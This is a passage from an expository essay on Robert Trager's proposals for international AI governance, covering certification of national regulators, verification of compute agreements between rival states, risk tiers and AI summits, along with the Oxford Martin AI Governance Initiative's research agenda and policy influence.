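Trager and colleagues do not say how certification would be withdrawn, but aviation practice suggests that an offer of help would come first. After ICAO's audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. If Valdria refused such help and lost its certificate, member states would stop buying its AI and chip suppliers would stop delivering to it. A carmaker in a member state would have to replace any Valdrian software it used or lose its own foreign customers. Valdria could still trade with countries outside the scheme, so the harm to it would depend on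 how much of the world market the members control.

### Other institutions, and what can stay national

Certification is one of several functions an international body could perform. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper with eleven authors including Trager, identify eight such functions and group them into four possible institutions:

| Institution | What it would do | Existing examples | Main difficulties |
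|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs | ICAO, FATF, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
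| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from companies |

The IAIO is a detailed version of the second institution. Ho and colleagues are more tentative about it than Trager and colleagues are in the later report. They note that a small club of like-minded states can decide quickly but may find it harder to add others later, whereas Trager and colleagues hope the possibility of a small club will encourage a wider agreement. Ho and colleagues also suggest offering access to the Collaborative's AI in return for accepting regulation, which is similar to the exchange in Stafford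 and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact.

International rules take effort to negotiate, so it matters which ones are worth pursuing. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which again includes Trager among its seventeen authors, applies four tests: whether harms cross borders, whether firms can escape rules by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

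Dennis and colleagues examine nine policy areas and see strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of companies that supply computing power, ways to trace the origin of content, tests of models, monitoring of incidents, and procedures for managing risk. They see lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. Their assessment narrows the earlier proposal, which presented certification as a possible remedy for algorithmic bias as well as for threats to public safety. They also give less support to international rules on chips than to the rest of the scheme, although export bans are one of the scheme's two main penalties.

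### Trager's own statements

Trager has defended the central idea of the 2023 report in interviews as his own preference. In early 2024 he told the Just Security podcast that people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often misunderstand what the IAEA does. They want a body to govern relations between powers such as the United States and China, but the IAEA's inspections mainly concern states without nuclear weapons. He also thought Washington was unlikely to let international inspectors into OpenAI's offices, because states have long assumed that the IAEA has spies among its staff. In his view, an audit of the American regulator would be easier to accept.

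By June 2024 Trager had added a reporting system to his proposals. *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (Trager, 2024), an interview with a University of California institute, describes it as one of three pillars of a regime, alongside international standards and audits of national regulators. AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power would both report large training runs. By combining the reports, authorities could detect a developer that had split one run between countries to stay below each country's threshold, much as banks' reports help expose money laundering. Computing providers could also refuse service to developers without the right permissions. Trager had argued for such a system at the Seoul AI summit the month before, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted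 at key summits* (2024).

Trager favors letting countries have different rules. He discussed the benefits of regulatory diversity in an August 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies*. The report he co-wrote that month argues that privacy law, for example, should reflect each society's values, and that states need common minimum rules only for shared dangers. In early 2024 he told Just Security that governments agreed to an extraordinary extent on principles, but that it was too soon to know how far they would diverge in practice. He expected arguments over where to negotiate, with some states preferring the United Nations and others a smaller group.

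At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China joined the United States and more than a dozen other countries in acknowledging the risks of misuse and misalignment (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A few months later, Trager judged that the summit had made it normal for governments to discuss security risks and had produced some agreement that global rules were needed, but very little discussion of what those rules should be. The hope in the 2023 report had been for a summit that went much further, starting work on the new regime and settling its structure within six months. Trager also pointed out that China had been among the first countries to adopt binding AI rules. In June 2024 he welcomed at least one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joining the safety commitments made in Seoul, but said that voluntary rules should not be the final step.

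Trager thinks governments and companies want regulation for different reasons, and that governments also differ among themselves. In the June 2024 interview, he said that leading AI states worried about weapons, while many others worried about being left behind and having no say. He also thought that the European Union had found it easier to be strict when the leading firms were foreign, and had become less sure once European firms began to do well. He told Just Security that companies sometimes ask for regulation to protect their profits, but that some sincerely want it because they trust themselves and not their competitors. He therefore takes seriously the danger of industry writing its own rules, but does not dismiss every proposal that industry supports.

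### Objections and replies

Banning imports from particular countries can look like protectionism. Trager and colleagues answer that World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions for safety, health or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting domestic firms. The agreements also favour rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO would supply. Trager and colleagues claim only that the bans appear compatible with trade law at first sight, and that the exceptions, which usually concern the final product, "arguably" cover production methods too. The uncertainty about production methods could be a serious weakness, because the IAIO's import rule depends on where a model was trained, which may make no difference to the product.

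Tracing AI is a greater practical difficulty. One version of the import rule would cover any AI involved in developing a product. A border official can easily find out where an aircraft comes from, but can't tell from looking at a chair whether its designer consulted an uncertified chatbot. The report proposes borrowing from the timber trade, where certified and uncertified planks look the same, so auditors follow wood through a chain of certified firms. Digital marks could help, and regulators that trusted each other would not need to inspect every link themselves. The report acknowledges that export controls would have to develop further to cope with software. The tracing proposal may be good enough for large commercial AI services, which have contracts and customer records, but it is much less convincing for models that anyone can download and run privately.

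Audits might also miss violations. Wasil and colleagues studied five international security agreements and concluded that strong verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it. The IAEA does carry out inspections, but even it began to investigate Iran's secret nuclear programme only after an opposition group revealed it in 2002. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a rival design in which an agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise and monitor national rules.

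Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would judge results as well as laws, could keep a register of specialised chips, and could use intelligence from member states, as the IAEA has done since the 1990s. States could also make their own checks, as the United States does in aviation. But leading AI states would inspect their own firms to keep the firms' secrets from outsiders, which would also make violations easier to hide. The report quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that people would trust a lift less if its sign said the building's owner had inspected it. His remark counts against self-inspection by the United States or China at least as much as it supports outside monitoring of smaller countries.

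Poorer states could find the standards too expensive to meet and so lose access to AI. Trager accepted in early 2024 that this was a real danger, but said that ICAO and the maritime body run large programmes to help such countries comply. He also said he could not see how these countries would gain a voice without some global framework. The IAIO's monitoring service would reduce the cost. Giving poorer states influence is harder, because the report also considers reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, which might otherwise refuse to join.

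The United States or China might still stay out. The report suggests starting with a smaller group and using access to its markets to attract the rest. This works only if outsiders need the members' markets more than the members need the outsiders' AI. If the United States stayed out, members that closed their markets to it would cut themselves off from many of the best models, and the ban on chip exports would be much less effective. Trager told Just Security that he knew of no convincing case in which major powers had limited their own development of a technology for which they had no military substitute. The scheme leaves out military AI, which makes it easier for such powers to accept, but the general-purpose models it covers also have military uses.

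### Prospects in late 2026

The US government currently opposes the kind of institution the report proposes. A White House official said the United States would press other members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). China is setting up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that it would work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). A certification body would need members in the same regions.

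Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The last two overlap with areas where Dennis and colleagues see strong benefits from international rules.

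Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Smaller powers may be more willing, since Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says they increasingly see a need to cooperate. However, a group without either leading AI power would face the leverage problem described above.

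A crisis could change these calculations. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think international efforts are at risk of failure and examine how a crisis might lead to coordination. Governments can move fast when they want to. Trager and colleagues point out that a conference of 52 governments in 1944 took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But the United States, which called that conference, now opposes new bodies for AI.

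No state has adopted the scheme as a whole, and no international body certifies countries' AI regulation. Some of its parts exist separately. The European Union and China have binding AI rules, and the EU's apply to foreign companies that sell there, but they test the company or its product, not the regulator in its home country. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chips or chip-making equipment to China, but they do so because of strategic rivalry rather than a failed audit. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, and ten other countries have similar bodies. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

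## The agenda of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

The certification scheme depends on a way for a government to check what its rival's computers are doing, and on agreed standards for judging how dangerous an AI system is. Neither existed in 2023, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has since worked on both.

The Oxford Martin School, which runs research programmes on global problems, launched the Initiative on 4 September 2023 alongside programmes on critical metals and net zero emissions, according to the School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023). Trager directs it with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and the School names Fazl Barez as the Initiative's technical director.

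The Initiative's five research areas are frontier AI, technical governance, international governance, the social impact of new technologies, and AI governance in China. Technical governance means technical analysis and tools that help governments choose and enforce rules. In March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in this area, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Much of the Initiative's research relies on outsiders. Its main report on verification has 27 authors, only ten of whom list the Initiative as an affiliation.

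### Checking what a rival computes

That report, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, examines which AI agreements states could verify, and how. It starts from a standard result about repeated games, that cooperation can last only if each side can detect cheating and respond to it. Suppose two states each gain 3 per period while both keep an agreement, a state gains 5 per period by cheating an honest partner, and both gain 1 per period once the agreement collapses. If cheating is detected after one period, a state does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. That threshold rises to about 84% if detection takes four periods, and if cheating is never detected, a state always gains more by cheating.

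Detecting treaty violations is hard partly because inspectors see more than the treaty requires, so openness can make a state less secure. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. In AI, a list of chip locations would help an attacker as well as an inspector.

It is also much easier to prove what a declared data centre is doing than to prove that no undeclared one exists. Harack and colleagues address this in part by pointing out that the supply of chips is finite. If a country is known to have a million advanced chips and its declared sites account for 950,000 of them, hidden projects can use at most the other 50,000, plus any chips the country has made or bought in secret.

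The report sorts possible agreements into five families. It rates an example from each, and two from the family of regulation:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share specialised chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
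| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already verify agreements that resemble older ones, such as deals on civilian nuclear energy. Rules about computation are new. Harack and colleagues propose to enforce them through chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

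The report describes four kinds of verification method. States can watch each other without permission, through satellites and intelligence agencies, which reveals the broad scale of an AI programme but not the details of its computations. They can use security features inside the AI chips, or attach separate devices to other equipment in the data centre. They can also rely on people, including inspectors, which is quick to set up but, according to the report, too unreliable to support an agreement by itself.

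The most ambitious proposal would let a state prove that it followed the rules without showing anyone its data:

1. While a data centre trains or runs a model, its hardware produces short strings of characters from the code and data involved. These strings, called cryptographic commitments, do not reveal the data, but they make it possible to detect a later substitution.
2. The state sends the strings to its rival and keeps the data.
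3. When the time comes for a check, it brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and jointly secure.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings.
5. They then test whether the computation followed the rules, using some tests that the rival keeps secret. Only the result leaves the building.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Alternatively, states could fit new devices to the network equipment that carries data between chips. These devices can be simple enough for both sides to inspect, or to manufacture together in an older factory. Adding new features to the AI chips themselves would take several years, and a rival would find it very hard to confirm that the features had no hidden purpose.

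Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Both periods begin when governments start a serious effort, so they do not predict a date. Nobody yet knows whether the neutral data centre can be built. Both sides would have to monitor it constantly without weakening its security. A state would also want proof that its rival's secret tests had no other purpose. The outlook is worse for weapons, because almost any design detail could help an enemy to counter them.

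To make their conclusions robust, the authors assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. These assumptions make the technical problem harder, so a scheme that works under them should also work in easier conditions. The scheme would still be politically difficult, because it requires rivals to inspect and monitor the hardware in each other's data centres. In early 2024 Trager thought Washington was unlikely to admit international inspectors even to OpenAI's offices. Keeping the data secret removes one reason for refusing, but foreign inspectors would still have to enter the buildings.

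If states accepted the system, it would fix a weakness in the certification scheme, under which the leading AI powers would inspect their own firms. Other governments would have direct evidence about computations, so they would not have to trust a national regulator. The system could also cover military AI, which the certification scheme leaves out.

### How other studies compare

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar but more guarded conclusion. They think states could "eventually" build six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and together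 the layers would cover each other's failures.

Baker and colleagues give people a larger role than Harack and colleagues do. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could set them up first, though it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers can probably be defeated until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Harack and colleagues try to include small data centres too. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing even though their problem is harder, which is a reason to treat their one-to-three-year estimate as a best case.

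A third study, Scher and Thiergart (2025), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments wanting to halt or limit AI development would need to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting systems can do. All three studies centre on computing hardware. But Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

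### What rivals could safely study together

A state is unlikely to trust verification equipment that its rival designed alone, so the two may have to develop it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they could do so safely. Trager is the last of its 22 authors.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. Their governments have cooperated much less, although in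 November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The paper considers four dangers. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It might expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues compare these dangers across four fields:

| Field | Why it might be safe to share | What could go wrong |
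|---|---|---|
| Verification | It confirms claims about a system and mostly does not improve the system | Leaks about chips or data-centre security; hidden flaws in the tools |
| Protocols and best practices | They mainly write down what all sides already know | States or firms may shape the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Some testing software reveals little about national systems | The same resources can build more powerful AI; a partner may tamper with them |
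| Evaluations of AI systems | Tests for false or biased content need no state secrets | Tests of dangerous abilities may reveal secrets or help to improve those abilities |

They think it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations are harder because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the same technique can make the model more useful. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" helped testers find out what it could do, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

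The differences within each field are as large as those between fields. Research on verification hardware could require detailed knowledge of advanced chips, which the United States restricts through export controls. Devices that don't depend on the chip's design would avoid part of this problem, and Harack and colleagues favour such devices for similar reasons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest preventing sabotage by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

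The paper compares the risks of cooperation in each field and leaves the specific benefits for later work. Its ranking therefore shows where cooperation would be least dangerous, which may not be where it would do the most good. The fields also depend on one another. In the neutral data centre, verification consists partly of running evaluations, so rivals that shared only verification tools would still have to decide how much to reveal about their tests.

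### Deciding how much risk is too much

Verification can show that a developer followed a rule, but not that the rule was good. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. The memo, based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with the precautions for each tier fixed in advance. Developers would place a system in a tier before its main training begins and reassess it at defined points, including after release. They should not release a system if no precautions could reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

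Many AI companies base their precautions on capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model can help with a dangerous biological procedure. Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating the probability and severity of the harm itself wherever possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Two systems with equal capabilities can pose different risks, because risk also depends on who might misuse them and how well society can defend itself. A company may know little about either, so the memo suggests that government AI safety institutes supply some of the information.

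In the memo's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. But society bears the risks of all companies together. If ten companies each released a system with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Every company would have met the standard, but the total risk would be nearly twice the 5% deemed unacceptable for a single system. Caputo and colleagues argue for common methods partly so that governments can see this overall risk. They also point out that, without regulation, companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

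The numerical approach suits cybersecurity because organisations already record attacks, and minor incidents will probably give warning of major ones. For harms that nobody can estimate usefully, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios, and tiers based on capabilities only where scenarios also fail. Loss of control over an AI system is hard to quantify, so the proposed standard is least precise for one of the dangers that most concern its authors, although it still requires developers to commit to a response beforehand.

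Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) catalogue unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They argue that companies, standards bodies and governments are writing guidance at the same time, and that these efforts may duplicate or contradict one another without a shared account of the difficulties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists related work on thresholds for advanced AI and on how industry practices compare with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

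### Scientific panels and summits

The Initiative has also published proposals for building agreement among governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* came out in August 2024, and a proposal for a UN scientific panel, subtitled *Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy*, followed in 2025. Both take up the idea of a commission to build expert consensus, which the 2023 paper on international institutions suggested. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025, but the UN's own advisory body had already recommended one, so the Initiative cannot take sole credit.

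Bucknall and colleagues also cite a precedent outside the UN, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Britain led in 2024 with 30 countries, including the United States and China. They treat it as evidence that rivals can agree on a description of the science, but warn that governments may put political pressure on such reports.

The summits have moved away from the purpose Trager hoped they would serve. The Initiative published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. It followed this with *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* in July 2026. By then the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in India. None of these meetings founded the kind of regime proposed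 in the certification report. The series did affect the Initiative's agenda in one practical way, because companies published risk frameworks to meet commitments they had made in Seoul, and the Initiative is trying to make those frameworks comparable through its work on risk tiers.

### How much of the agenda is Trager's

The international work has the clearest connection to Trager's earlier research. The Initiative describes its themes as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war, and names competition between states as a main obstacle. The verification report lists its authors roughly in order of contribution, with Harack first and Trager second. The two were also the first two authors of the certification report, with Anka Reuel third. Harack has continued the work, arguing in *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the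 secrets of states or firms.

Harack and colleagues cite the race models to support the claim that competition makes accidents and misuse more likely, and the certification report as an earlier proposal. They cite none of Trager's work on diplomatic signalling, even though their own report is about how a state can make a rival believe what it says. Their technical proposals come from cryptography and computer hardware, fields in which Trager had not previously published.

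Trager is the last author on the papers about risk tiers, open problems and cooperation between rivals. In technical fields the last author is often the senior researcher, but the position does not show who had the ideas. Much of the reasoning about risk tiers comes from safety engineering in industries such as nuclear power.

Trager's influence is even harder to see in the Initiative's papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. One of them, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examines whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers. These papers fit the expertise of Barez, who leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab at Oxford with Trager, according to TSG Lab. The lab is part of the university's engineering department. Trager may have done much to bring such researchers together with policy specialists, but the researchers' methods do not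 obviously draw on his models of diplomacy or technology races.

### Evidence of influence on policy

The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits the Initiative with informing policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, and says that its affiliates hold senior positions in the EU AI Office and Britain's AI institute. It also says that the Initiative helped set the agenda for the 2026 summit in India through an official preparatory meeting. The School is describing its own programme, and it does not identify any rule that changed as a result of the Initiative's work.

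The AI Standards Hub, a British programme on technical standards, lists Marta Ziosi, first author of *Open Problems*, as a vice-chair of a working group for the EU code of practice, so a member of the Initiative had a direct part in drafting official guidance. This does not show that the Initiative's papers shaped the code. The March 2025 draft already called for risk tiers, three months before Caputo and colleagues published their memo.

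*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, describes verification as fundamental to trust and enforcement in AI governance. The Initiative lists the report among its own publications, so it is weak evidence of outside support for the Initiative's approach. The Initiative's researchers have also given evidence to the British Parliament. All this shows that officials invite its members to speak and sometimes to help write guidance, but it is harder to establish that they affect what governments decide.
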